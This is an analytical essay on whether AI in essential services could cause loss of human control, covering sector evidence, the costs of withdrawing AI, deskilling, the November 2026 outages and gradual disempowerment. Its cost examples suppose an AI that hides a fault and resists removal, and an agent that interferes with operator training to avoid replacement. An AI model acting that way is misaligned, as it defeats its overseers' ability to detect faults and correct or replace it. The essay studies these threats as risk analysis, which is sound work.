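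Many of these examples involve older machine learning systems, which developers train for one job, such as spotting suspicious payments. These systems may have a great deal of authority but no strategic capacity. Language-model agents have shown some strategic skills but often work as advisers. Claim 3 requires authority and strategic capacity in the same system, so counting the two groups together would make the claim look better supported than it is.

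**Electricity.** According to a 2024 Department of Energy report cited by ARI, the industry has long used machine learning to analyse data from sensors, meters and power plants. Generative AI is extending this to planning, permits and grid operations. The report's researchers warned that large models can produce outputs that vary at random unless engineers take precautions. "Grid operations" could mean anything from summarising an alarm to opening a circuit breaker, and ARI gives no example of a language-model agent opening one. ARI's examples fall far short of one written scenario that Stix and colleagues reviewed, in which American utilities hand much of the grid to increasingly powerful AI, and it blacks out large areas to keep the system balanced.

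**Finance.** Banks have used AI to detect fraud for over a decade, and they also use it in trading and lending. A fraud model that blocks a card payment at the till acts before anyone can approve the decision. That makes it an autonomous controller, but only over that payment, and the bank can reverse the block after a phone call. A trading program can do more damage just as quickly. The generative tools in ARI's examples are closer to advisers. In a 2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 120 chief financial officers described using them to find data, write reports and run forecasts.

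The evidence is thinnest for hospitals. Sharma and Pursiainen mention delivery robots and robot-assisted surgery, but robotic assistance need not involve a language model or let the machine decide anything. Hospitals that examine their own systems should include tools that only rank patients. An AI that moves a scan to the top of a radiologist's list makes no diagnosis, but it decides who waits, and the radiologist may not see which scans it moved down.

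In the US, the Food and Drug Administration uses AI to review drug applications, and the border agency uses it to analyse crossing patterns. The official who signs the final decision is formally in charge. But if that official reads only an AI summary, and it omits a drug's side effect, the summary could determine the outcome.

**Defence.** This sector has the strongest evidence of language models being used close to high-stakes decisions. ARI, relying partly on press reports, writes that the US military has used AI on classified data for real-time targeting in Iran. One of the reports it cites describes Anthropic's language model Claude as central to that campaign. In 2026 the Pentagon made Palantir's Maven Smart System an official long-term programme, and it aims eventually to build the system into command and control throughout the armed forces. Pete Hegseth, who heads the department,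 wrote in January that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This is the strategic pressure on deployment that Bengio and colleagues describe. But an AI that suggests targets is acting as an adviser, and ARI does not report who approved each target or how many minutes they had.

Many announcements also describe trials rather than routine use. In a 2025 study that ARI cites, 60% of the organisations surveyed had evaluated AI tools built for businesses, but only 5% had put one into regular operation. But a trial can become routine quickly. SMART expanded from one region to the whole country in seven weeks.

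### Authority through software, suppliers and staff

An AI with no access to a control room can still affect what happens there by writing its software. Suppose a program prevents the control-room agent from switching off more than one district at a time, and a programmer at a supplier uses a different AI to update that program. If the new version mistakenly removes the limit, the agent gains authority that nobody decided to give it. The second AI isn't on the company's list of AI systems because only the supplier uses it.

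AI already writes a good deal of code. In a 2025 survey, 51% of professional developers said they used AI tools daily. Microsoft's chief executive has said that AI writes about 30% of the company's code, and GitHub, which Microsoft owns, claims that its Copilot tool writes 46% of code, presumably counting only programmers who use it. The last two figures are companies' claims about their own products, and neither shows how much AI-written code ends up in power stations or hospitals. A programmer who reviews AI-written code has the same difficulty as the shift manager, and it gets worse in an emergency, when hospitals and utilities rush to repair newly discovered flaws and have less time to read each repair.

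Shared suppliers are another indirect way for AI to affect a service. Only a few companies build the large models that other products rely on. Thapa and colleagues define an AI system's supply chain as everything needed to build and run it, from training data and model weights to cloud computing and updates. A fault anywhere in this chain could cause several systems to fail at once. The electricity company might buy its forecasting tool, maintenance planner and help desk from three firms and find that all three use the same model on the same cloud. Its list therefore needs to include the name and version of each tool's underlying model, and who can update that model without the company's permission.

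Staff also use unapproved AI tools, which Thapa and colleagues call shadow AI. An engineer might paste an alarm log into a public chatbot and follow its advice, leaving no record that an AI was involved. The company can look for this in its network records, but those records won't show what people do on their own phones. Asking staff anonymously, with a promise not to punish them, would probably reveal more.

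### What adoption figures count

Some adoption figures give the share of firms that use AI. In these figures, a bakery that writes its menus with a chatbot counts the same as a power company that lets an AI agent control a grid. If the power company already used AI to draft letters, giving an agent control of the grid wouldn't change the figure.

Other statistics count the people who use AI. A 2024 survey by the accounting firm Ernst & Young found that 64% of US federal employees, and 51% of state and local ones, used AI applications daily or several times a week. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. Such figures suggest how many people might become dependent on AI or use it without approval, but they don't show what the AI can do unless someone stops it.

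A regulator could learn more by asking each operator for the most harmful action its AI could complete before a person could intervene. The answers would be hard to combine into a national percentage, but they would show the difference in potential harm between AI at a bakery and AI at a power company.

### How far claim 3 holds, sector by sector

The table gives a judgement for late November 2026, based mainly on American evidence. It covers only systems with at least some strategic skill, so it excludes a fraud detector with full control over card payments.

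| Sector | Authority in practice | Does claim 3 hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Air traffic | SMART advises on routes and timing, and has no apparent strategic skill | No |
| Electricity | Machine learning analyses grid data; language models support planning and operations | Unproven |
| Finance | Narrow models can act alone; generative tools mostly advise | Unproven |
| Hospitals | Little evidence that language models hold authority | Unproven |
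| Government | Many staff use AI, mostly as an adviser | Partly, where officials approve its work without checking |
| Defence | Language models support targeting in real operations | Closest, depending on how carefully people check each target |

Several of these answers could change if we count the indirect authority that language models have through the software they write. Some models are also good at finding security flaws, and programmers are under pressure to approve the models' code quickly. An operator in any of these sectors could limit every AI system to giving advice and still run its service on code that no person has read closely.

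## How to estimate the cost of taking back control

Claim 4 is that dependence will make withdrawing an AI system slow or costly. An electricity company can roughly estimate this cost for its own service. Most of it comes from the time staff need to notice that something is wrong, take away the AI's authority and get the service running without it.

Any of these steps can be the slowest. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within an hour and a half, but many machines stayed down until somebody repaired them by hand, and some airlines needed days to recover. In the North American blackout of August 2003, which cut power to about 50 million people, the delay came at the start. Alarm software in an Ohio utility's control room failed without warning, and for more than an hour the operators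 didn't realise they were no longer seeing what was happening on the grid.

A simple formula combines the delays:

*L* = *C* × (*f* × *d* + *r* + *s*)

*L* is the total loss, and *C* is the cost of one hour of full outage. The hours needed to detect the problem, revoke the AI's authority and restore the service are *d*, *r* and *s*. Before detection, the problem harms only a share of the service, *f*. The formula treats the whole service as stopped while staff revoke the AI's authority and restore the service, which is cautious for a control room where nobody knows which orders to trust.

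### Which services can stop safely

The cost of an hour's outage depends heavily on whether the service has a safe state. Most services have a partial one, because staff can usually halt some of the work but not the rest. The table gives a rough division.

| Service | What staff can usually halt | What can't wait |
|---|---|---|
| Air traffic | Departures | Aircraft already in the air |
| Electricity | One power station, or one district for a short time | The grid as a whole |
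| Payments | Large transfers, for some hours | Food and fuel purchases by people without cash |
| Hospitals | Planned operations | Emergencies and intensive care |
| Courts | Most hearings | Bail and urgent protection orders |
| Welfare | New decisions, if the office repeats last month's payments | First claims from people with no income |

On 13 November 2026, the communications network for American air traffic control became unstable, and the government put the system into its safe state by stopping departures nationwide. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *FAA chief explains cause of chaos that hobbled U.S. air traffic* (2026), the FAA knew only at the time that the network had more traffic than it could handle and that lives would be at risk if it failed. More than two weeks passed before the FAA and its contractor explained the cause in detail. A grid company in the same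 position would have had to keep supplying power while it investigated.

IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026) reports that aircraft could still land because some radar feeds and radio frequencies kept working. If every radio had failed, landing them would have been much harder. So an operator needs to check that staff can reach the safe state without the system they are trying to shut down.

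Halting is also expensive. At a hearing on 1 December, a member of Congress put travellers' losses from grounded flights at $2 billion, according to The New Republic's *FAA Chief Blows Off Responsibility for Grounded Flight Losses*. Most safe states also get worse with time. A welfare office can repeat last month's payments once without much harm, but by the sixth month many of the amounts will be wrong. Postponing a cancer operation by a day is safer than postponing it by a month.

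### Bainbridge's ironies

How long restoration takes depends on whether the staff can still do the work. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why they might not be able to, using examples mainly from industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people, who usually have to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

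People are bad at monitoring automated systems. Bainbridge drew on earlier research showing that even a highly motivated person can't effectively watch a mostly unchanging display for more than about half an hour. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault becomes too large. The control-room agent might unintentionally hide a fault this way for weeks, so automation can increase the time needed for detection as well as restoration.

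Taking over is harder still. Without practice, operators lose manual skill and knowledge of how a plant behaves under unusual conditions. They also need an up-to-date mental picture of what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that operators in some plants arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up this picture. An operator who has just been called in by an alarm doesn't have it. Operators usually have to take over when something is already wrong, so they need more skill than on an ordinary day.

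Bainbridge also warned that an automated plant relies on skills that its first supervisors often gained by running it by hand and that their successors will never acquire. A company's first years with an AI agent are therefore a poor guide to how easily it could take back control in the tenth. She recommended short periods of manual control on every shift, or simulators where that wasn't possible, although simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen.

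Her final irony is that the most successful automation may need the largest investment in training, because staff get so little practice. A manager looking at the budget would probably conclude the opposite, since the manual procedures haven't been needed for years.

### Skill loss in colonoscopy

Few studies have directly measured skill loss from AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of it in only one study, Budzyń et al. (2025). That study concerned colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI marks suspicious spots on the doctor's screen.

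Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced such an AI but still performed some colonoscopies without it. They compared unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with those from the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. The difference of six percentage points had a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, and a decline remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors. If the AI caused the decline, doctors would miss adenomas in about 60 more patients for every 1,000 they examined without AI.

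The study can't establish that the AI was the cause. Nobody assigned doctors or patients at random, the two periods fell in different seasons, and the patients seen without AI after its arrival may have differed from the earlier ones. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, gives similar reasons for caution about blaming AI alone. Trials that plan the comparison in advance are a better test, and *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports one.

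Even taken at face value, the result is much less severe than a control room where nobody can run the grid. The doctors could still perform colonoscopies, and they had used the AI for three months at most. But the decline would be hard to notice in practice, because a patient with a missed adenoma goes home believing that nothing is wrong. The cost formula would also leave it out, because it counts a service as fully restored once it is running again, so a hospital that switched off its AI and kept to its timetable would record no outage.

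### Four versions of one failure

The following example uses invented figures for the electricity company. A full outage costs $10 million an hour, and a faulty AI harms a tenth of the service until somebody notices. An "ordinary fault" is one the AI doesn't try to hide. In the last two rows, the AI conceals the problem for six days, then resists removal for another day.

| Case | Hours to detect | Hours to revoke | Hours to restore | Loss |
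|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fault, practised staff | 1 | 1 | 6 | $71 million |
| Ordinary fault, manual skill lost | 1 | 1 | 96 | $971 million |
| AI conceals and resists, practised staff | 144 | 24 | 6 | $444 million |
| AI conceals and resists, manual skill lost | 144 | 24 | 96 | $1.344 billion |

For the first row, the sum is $10 million × (0.1 × 1 + 1 + 6). Losing the manual skill adds $900 million, and the AI's concealment and resistance add $373 million. Each adds the same amount whether or not the other occurs. So with these figures, dependence alone accounts for about 70% of the extra cost in the worst case, and a company could lose that $900 million even if the AI had no strategic capacity.

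That proportion depends on the figures used. Concealment and resistance would cost more than the loss of skill if the hidden fault harmed more than about 47% of the service instead of 10%, or if the AI kept a 10% fault hidden for longer than 28 days. For comparison, OpenAI took eight days to detect its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and a delay that long would raise the third row to $492 million.

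The formula also adds the two dangers as if they were separate, although dependence can make concealment easier, because staff who have forgotten how the grid normally behaves will take longer to notice a fault.

A company can use the example to decide how much to spend on its fallback. If it expects one ordinary fault every ten years, keeping staff practised saves an average of $90 million a year, so training is worthwhile if it costs less than that. The same calculation can't be done for an AI that resists giving back control, because nobody knows how likely that is.

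The formula counts the hundredth hour of a blackout the same as the first, although backup generators may have run out of fuel by then. It also leaves out deaths, which restoring service can't reverse. It can overstate the loss too, because engineers usually restore a service in parts. The most serious problem for the argument about loss of control is that the formula assumes restoration eventually succeeds. If an AI could keep undoing the repairs, both *s* and the loss would have no upper limit.

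### When many operators share a defect

The calculation so far concerns one company. Suppose that 20 operators each have a 1% chance of a serious AI failure in any year. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least ten operators fail in the same year is the sum, for *k* from 10 to 20, of

(number of ways to choose *k* operators from 20) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁰⁻ᵏ

This comes to about 2 in 10¹⁵, which is effectively zero. If all 20 use the same model and one shared defect causes every failure, they always fail together, and the chance rises to 1%.

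Each operator's own risk is 1% in both cases, so a regulator who inspected them separately would notice no difference. The shared defect usually produces a better record, because no operator fails in 99% of years. With independent failures, at least one of the 20 operators fails in about 18% of years, and the others can learn from it.

Real operators fall between these extremes, but even a small shared risk makes joint failure much more likely. If only a tenth of each operator's risk came from a common defect, the chance of ten or more failing together would still be about 0.1%, hundreds of billions of times what it would be if they failed independently.

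A joint failure would also cost more than the same failures spread over many years. At $971 million each, 20 ordinary faults without practised staff would cost $19.4 billion. But a company normally borrows repair crews from its neighbours, and in a joint failure the neighbours would need their own crews. If this shortage doubled the restoration time, the total would be about $38.6 billion.

### The outages of November 2026

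Two large failures in November 2026 provide real cases for checking this reasoning. On 12 November, Microsoft 365, a package of email and office services, failed for customers around the world. The next day the FAA stopped flights. On 14 November FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford said there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related" in the flight stoppage, according to IBTimes UK, and Microsoft also ruled out AI as the cause of its outage. Both failures therefore show how much disruption dependence on ordinary software and equipment can cause.

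Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) traces its outage to a defect in the gateway servers that handle connections to its email service. An earlier fix had introduced the defect in July. According to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026), load tests missed it because they used different traffic and older hardware. On 12 November, extra traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, coincided with peak demand in North America while about 14% of capacity was offline. Servers stopped responding, and the system sent their traffic to the remaining servers, which then failed too.

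In the FAA's case, a contractor, L3Harris, was replacing old copper lines with fibre. Bedford told Congress that a technician had failed to install a router in Arkansas on 21 October. The technician returned on 13 November and forced the change through, unaware that the main fibre line had a fault. This flooded a backup line with signals, according to Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026). L3Harris instead emphasised its investigation's finding that two types of router were incompatible, according to Hanson (2026), *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*. The instability reached 17 of the FAA's 22 en-route centres.

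| | Microsoft 365 | US flights |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier record | Over three months without trouble | At least 68 trouble-free installations of the same device |
| Trigger | Extra traffic, peak demand and missing capacity | A forced router installation |
| How it spread | Failed servers' traffic moved to the others | Signals flooded a backup line and overloaded old equipment |
| Time to recover | 23 hours 50 minutes | Under five hours, then days of disrupted travel |
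| Estimated loss | About $7 billion | About $2 billion for travellers |

The figure of 68 earlier installations comes from Head Topics' *FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford Faces Lawmakers Over Historic Ground Stop*, which also reports that the instability disrupted primary and backup lines at the same time. A backup shortens restoration only if the fault that stops the main system can't also stop the backup. Even 68 successes are compatible with a failure rate of about 4% per installation.

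Microsoft's recovery shows that a defect can become harder to fix while it goes unnoticed, even if it does no harm during that time. Microsoft's usual tools for undoing a change couldn't quickly reverse one made months earlier, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*. Engineers had to write a new update, then take each server out of service, restart it, apply the patch, restart it again and return it to use. Some servers failed again when they came back because so much traffic was waiting for them. The formula treats detection and restoration as separate, but here the long delay in finding the defect slowed restoration.

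Outside Microsoft, the effects depended on each organisation's fallback. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports that the outage affected hundreds of British hospitals, surgeries and community health services. Some staff turned to paper records, and some hospitals cancelled operations. British police forces lost email and online reporting, but the public could still telephone them. Because these organisations could not prevent or repair the defect, they could control only how well they worked until it was fixed.

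The $7 billion estimate, from the consultancy Anderson Economic Group, equals roughly $290 million an hour, nearly 30 times the figure in the invented example. It is only an estimate, and many of the services kept partly working. The hourly cost of the flight stoppage is even harder to estimate, because passengers were still waiting for seats long after the network had recovered. An operator using the formula should count restoration time until the backlog clears.

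### Did AI-driven patching cause the failures?

More failures followed within days. JPMorgan Chase's online banking broke down on 16 November, and Apple, Marriott and the US National Security Agency (NSA) had outages the next day. JPMorgan Chase blamed an internal software bug, Apple an internal update and the NSA a problem during routine maintenance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’*.

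Many experts and officials suspected that AI had contributed indirectly to the outages. AI tools now find security flaws in software very quickly, and attackers can use the same tools, so organisations hurry to install patches. The Business Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) reports that Microsoft addressed more than 1,200 flaws that month, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. Yuval Itzchakov, technology chief at a security company, told the paper that emergency patches reach core systems within hours, often without full testing, and change components that everything else depends on.

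The theory fits some of the outages much better than others. According to Head Topics' *Recent Tech Outages Linked to Surge in Software Patches, Experts Say*, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, linked the NSA's outage directly to patches for flaws that AI had helped find in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that banks had given a similar explanation. The theory is untested for Microsoft, because the company hasn't said what its July fix was for. It fits the FAA's outage poorly, because the technician was installing a router as part of a long-planned upgrade.

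Others doubted that the outages were unusual. MeriTalk (2026) reports that Rob Karas, an official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), compared the week's outages with those of the previous 52 weeks and found that they "were up a little bit" but not significantly. His finding weakens technology executive T.J. Marlin's argument in the Los Angeles Times that so many failures were unlikely to be a coincidence. In a country with thousands of large computer systems, some fail every week, and after two spectacular outages journalists report failures they would otherwise have ignored.

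But the count doesn't settle the dispute over patching. A brief website failure and a nationwide flight stoppage each count as one outage. The count also compares one week with a year in which the flood of patches had already begun, so it could miss a gradual rise. And Karas spoke on 18 November about the previous week, so his figures may leave out the failures at JPMorgan Chase and the NSA. They are good evidence against a sudden rise in failures, but weak evidence about whether patching has made failures more common.

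Slowing the patches down would give attackers more time to use the flaws, but organisations may be able to choose better which patches to rush. Of about 100,000 flaws made public in 2026, researchers knew of 1,363 that anyone had exploited, according to a security specialist quoted in The Business Times. An operator that could tell which flaws were urgent would have time to test the other patches properly.

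If the patching theory is right, AI contributed to these outages without having authority over the services that failed, and no AI needed to resist anyone. People had to make risky changes faster than they could test them, in systems that needed to keep running.

### Recovery in days, or never

The failures in November give some support to opponents of the loss-of-control argument. At the worst point, more than 80% of Microsoft's gateway servers stopped responding, but the company restored the service within a day. The FAA had flights moving again the same evening. If failures on that scale end so quickly, it is reasonable to ask why one involving AI would be permanent.

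However, the conditions for recovery were good. Neither failure changed in response to the repairs, and both organisations could call on engineers who understood the equipment. The outages therefore resemble the first row of the invented example, in which practised staff deal with an ordinary fault, and provide little evidence about the other three rows.

Recovery from an attack is usually slower, because staff must also make sure that the attacker has left nothing behind. Leo Simonovich of Siemens Energy, writing in the trade magazine POWER, describes attack and recovery times as "minutes to exploit, months to recover". He gives no data for the recovery time, and his job in industrial cybersecurity may give him a reason to stress the danger. Even if recovery does take months, the loss of control is temporary.

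A permanent loss of control would require more, such as an AI that could undo every repair or survive every attempt to remove it. Neither November outage came close to that. Control could also be lost permanently if a society lost its skills so completely that nobody could teach them again. That seems unlikely while manuals and retired operators still exist, though rebuilding a profession could take years.

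A company could also keep a faulty AI indefinitely because removing it always looks too expensive. Suppose the staff in the worst case have just discovered the hidden fault. They can't recover the losses from the past six days. Removing the AI would take 24 hours of revocation and 96 hours of restoration, and would cost $1.2 billion. Leaving it in place costs $1 million an hour, or $24 million a day, so removal would pay for itself only after 50 days. With practised staff, removal would cost $300 million and pay for itself in less than two weeks.

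A manager who considered only the coming month would remove the AI if the staff were practised and keep it if they weren't. The same calculation would give the same answer the next month. The company could remove the AI whenever it chose to pay the cost, but it might never do so, which is close to what Bengio and colleagues call passive loss of control.

The company could cut the cost of removing the AI by $900 million if it trained operators while the AI was still running the grid. A strategically capable agent might interfere with the training if it expected the company to replace it as soon as the operators were ready, whereas an ordinary program with the same fault wouldn't.

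## How to judge whether gradual deployment leaves time to correct mistakes

A company with a faulty AI that costs too much to remove has usually passed up chances to remove it for less money. Opponents of the loss-of-control argument expect most organisations to take those chances. They argue that AI enters essential services in steps, so an early mistake harms few people and serves as a warning to everyone else. Claim 5 is that the correction will come too late. Neither side can be right about every service, because some faults appear within days and others take years, by which time the people who knew the old way of working may have left.

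### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the fullest case for optimism in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They describe four stages, moving at different speeds, by which a technology enters society. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns these into products. Adoption is one person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of its use, which may require companies to reorganise and governments to change the law. In his slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan stresses the difference between models and products, because testing a model can't establish whether a product built on it is useful.

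A laboratory could double a model's skill in a few months without changing much in the electricity control room, because the electricity company would still have to choose a product, connect it to old equipment, retrain its staff and satisfy its regulator. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly in safety-critical work. According to Prospect magazine, they think AI will take decades to transform most fields, partly because hospital systems that predict conditions such as sepsis have often failed in real use and driverless cars kept meeting unusual situations on the road.

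They restated the argument later that year in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. AI does good or harm when somebody deploys it, not when a developer builds it, so people have many opportunities to intervene between the two. They also argue that people can control an AI without aligning it. Aligning a system means giving it goals that match what people want, whereas controlling it means limiting what it can do, whatever its goals are. In the control room, a relay that physically prevents the agent from disconnecting more than one district at a time would restrain a confused agent and a scheming one equally well. The agent couldn't get past the relay by improving its own design. Narayanan and Kapoor write that this kind of control "doesn't even seem particularly hard" and needs no scientific breakthrough.

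Narayanan and Kapoor also prefer resilience to prediction. Most observers didn't foresee that chatbots would encourage some users' delusions, and many predicted AI manipulation of elections that didn't happen. If forecasts are this unreliable, it makes sense to prepare to absorb and repair many kinds of harm. A follow-up from May 2026, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, compares resilience, which spreads defences across society, with nonproliferation, which relies on the single barrier of keeping dangerous AI in a few hands. It adds that policymakers have to invest heavily in resilience, or events will force them into harsher and less effective measures. The optimism therefore depends on that investment, and a power company that gets rid of its training simulator to save money is doing the opposite of what Narayanan and Kapoor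 recommend.

### How slow has adoption been?

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of their claims, including that AI diffuses slowly and that control is sufficient without alignment. The project's members wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years.

Much of this dispute concerns what counts as adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a company can deploy a new feature to hundreds of millions of people without many of them using it. Nearly a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. A survey found that most American doctors used AI, but that figure included doctors who used it to transcribe dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

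These figures are good evidence against the most enthusiastic claims about adoption, but they are old, and some of the examples given with them now support the case for slow adoption less well. In September 2025, air traffic control was cited as an example of how institutions get stuck, because it still ran on mid-20th-century technology. By late 2026 the core of the service was still changing slowly, as that example would suggest, but SMART, the FAA's advisory tool, had spread across the country within weeks. An AI can start to influence a service's decisions long before the service modernises its older systems.

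The sepsis example also shows, however, that cautious hospitals can adopt a poor tool. When researchers at the University of Michigan tested a sepsis predictor in 2021, it missed about two-thirds of the patients there who developed the condition. Hundreds of American hospitals were already using it, and it took an outside study to reveal how poor it was.

"AI as Normal Technology" also predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Recent evidence casts doubt on both predictions, though AI's forecasting results do not refute the first. In Hackenburg's experiment, AI persuaded people to give to charity. They sacrificed only part of a £1 bonus, but the result matters for control because a supervisor whom the AI can persuade is a much weaker limit than a relay.

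*AI Is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a critique on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. That seems logically right, because slow adoption in 2025 is evidence about the next few years, but weaker evidence about what happens once AI can do most of the work of adopting AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that laws, institutions and other outside bottlenecks would still apply. They also concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems learn to improve themselves.

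### Losing influence without a takeover

Other researchers accept that change will be gradual but reach the opposite conclusion. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, cultures and states have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people to function. People steer these systems visibly by voting and choosing what to buy, and less visibly through their work, because they can refuse to do it, leave or ask for more. If AI does the work instead, both kinds of influence weaken.

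About 60% of America's national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of its output. Companies make what people want because people have wages to spend. If AI replaced most workers, wages would no longer give companies that reason. Ideas that ruined the communities holding them have tended to disappear with those communities, but AI systems could keep such ideas in circulation without human believers. States have depended on citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by AI profits with today's oil states, which can ignore their citizens because they don't need to tax them.

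Kulveit and colleagues argue that using a healthy institution to rescue a failing one can make another problem worse. If AI takes people's jobs, for example, the government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Companies that had grown rich from AI could also spend some of the money on lobbying against limits on it.

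Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have little say in what the economy produces or what the government does. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get necessities, for instance because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

Human expertise can start to decline before any AI is good enough to replace anyone. If a young engineer expects AI to run the grid by the time she qualifies, she will train for something else, and employers have less reason to pay for her training. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. It could leave a control room with no one trained to succeed its current operators while the AI is still only an adviser.

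The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts "decisive" AI catastrophes, which happen abruptly, with "accumulative" ones, in which smaller harms gradually weaken society until some event brings it down. The Czech philosopher Petr Jedlička, summarizing her view in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), lists manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights among these harms.

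A hypothetical example shows why the harms could escape notice. Suppose a town has three independent protections against a long blackout, and each has a 10% chance of failing in an emergency. The chance that all three fail is 0.1³, or 1 in 1,000. Over several years, staff cuts, cyberattacks and public distrust of official warnings each raise one protection's chance of failing to 30%. Each protection still works most of the time, and no single change looks like an emergency, but the chance that all three fail is now 27 times as high, at 0.3³, or 27 in 1,000.

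Neither account requires an AI that works against people. Kulveit and colleagues assume no coordinated power-seeking by AI, and most of the harms in Kasirzadeh's account could come from people misusing AI or from several systems interacting badly. However, an AI that replaced executives, lobbyists and generals would need strategic skill. In the gradual scenario, the AI uses that skill on behalf of whoever employs it, and people lose influence because nobody needs them any more. Ordinary software couldn't fully substitute for such an AI, because it couldn't replace so many people.

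The two camps disagree about whether society's ability to correct mistakes stays constant while AI spreads. Narayanan and Kapoor expect courts, professions, regulators and firms to restrain AI at every stage, while Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to replace people inside those institutions. One way to test this in a particular service is to measure, at each stage of deployment, how long the staff would need to get it running by hand. If the time stays at six hours, Narayanan and Kapoor are right about that service so far. If it rises to two days and then to a week, the company is losing the ability that was supposed to protect it.

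### Would people put up with it?

Jedlička objects that both gradual accounts leave out resistance. In them, each loss of influence only makes the next more likely, but real societies also produce feedback that slows or reverses a change. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, striking American screenwriters demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers AI threatens today are skilled professionals, who may organise more effectively than the weavers did.

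He also doubts that disempowerment would be uniform across the world, because the European Union, China and the United States regulate AI so differently. He thinks that if enough people believe AI is about to take over, they may stop it before it can, and the warning would then prove wrong. He calls this a "social singularity", meaning a break in society that the expectation of advanced AI causes before the technology arrives.

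Jedlička's objection is fair, but he overstates it. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss protest, regulation and cultural opposition to AI, and they give reasons to expect each to fail. Governments have always needed police and soldiers willing to carry out orders, and automated forces would remove that check. Rules that limit AI make companies give up profits, so companies will look for ways around them. If one country restrains AI, it may fall behind countries that don't. Kulveit and colleagues therefore anticipate much of the criticism, but they don't estimate how strong the resistance would be or when it would come. Neither does Jedlička, who accepts that the gradual scenario could continue for a long time before a sudden revolt interrupted it.

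His historical examples also don't clearly support his position. The machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived, as he says himself, and a failed uprising can strengthen the order it was meant to overthrow. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, so resistance is strongest early on, when the harm is hardest to see. Control-room operators who walked out in the agent's first year could force the company to negotiate, but after ten years there might be no operators left to walk out.

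Resistance corrects a mistake in an essential service only if someone has kept a fallback ready. If angry customers forced the company to switch off its agent after the operators had retired, the power would go out. Jedlička's argument is therefore a reason to think permanent disempowerment is less likely, but not that the transition would be safe.

### When a small trial protects everyone else

Suppose forty power companies plan to adopt the same control-room agent, and one goes first. Its trial protects the other 39 only under certain conditions:

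- The fault has to show itself during the trial. A defect that appears only in a rare ice storm may not.
- The first company has to be able to go back to its old arrangement. Otherwise it learns about the fault but has to live with it.
- The other companies have to hear about the fault and act on it. The first company may prefer to keep quiet, and its supplier has even more reason to.
- The others have to wait. If they all install the agent in the second month, a fault that surfaces in the sixth month harms them all.

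Waiting longer between steps gives faults more time to appear, but it also gives operators at the first company to adopt the AI more time to forget how to do the work themselves. A slow introduction therefore protects the other companies best if the first company pays to keep its operators in practice throughout the trial.

The race between discovery and expansion can be put in numbers. Suppose a hidden defect enters a system when 5% of sites use it, and surfaces 12 months later. If use doubles every *D* months, the share of sites exposed after *t* months is

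5% × 2^(*t*/*D*)

until every site has the system. The last column of the table assumes that engineers need three more months to trace the defect and stop new installations.

| Use doubles every | Exposed when the defect surfaces | Exposed when installations stop |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 10% | 12% |
| 6 months | 20% | 28% |
| 3 months | 80% | 100% |

Halving the doubling time from six months to three quadruples the exposure, from 20% to 80%. It also leaves much less time to respond. With a three-month doubling time, the system reaches every site about a month after the defect surfaces, so a three-month investigation would finish too late to keep it out of any of them.

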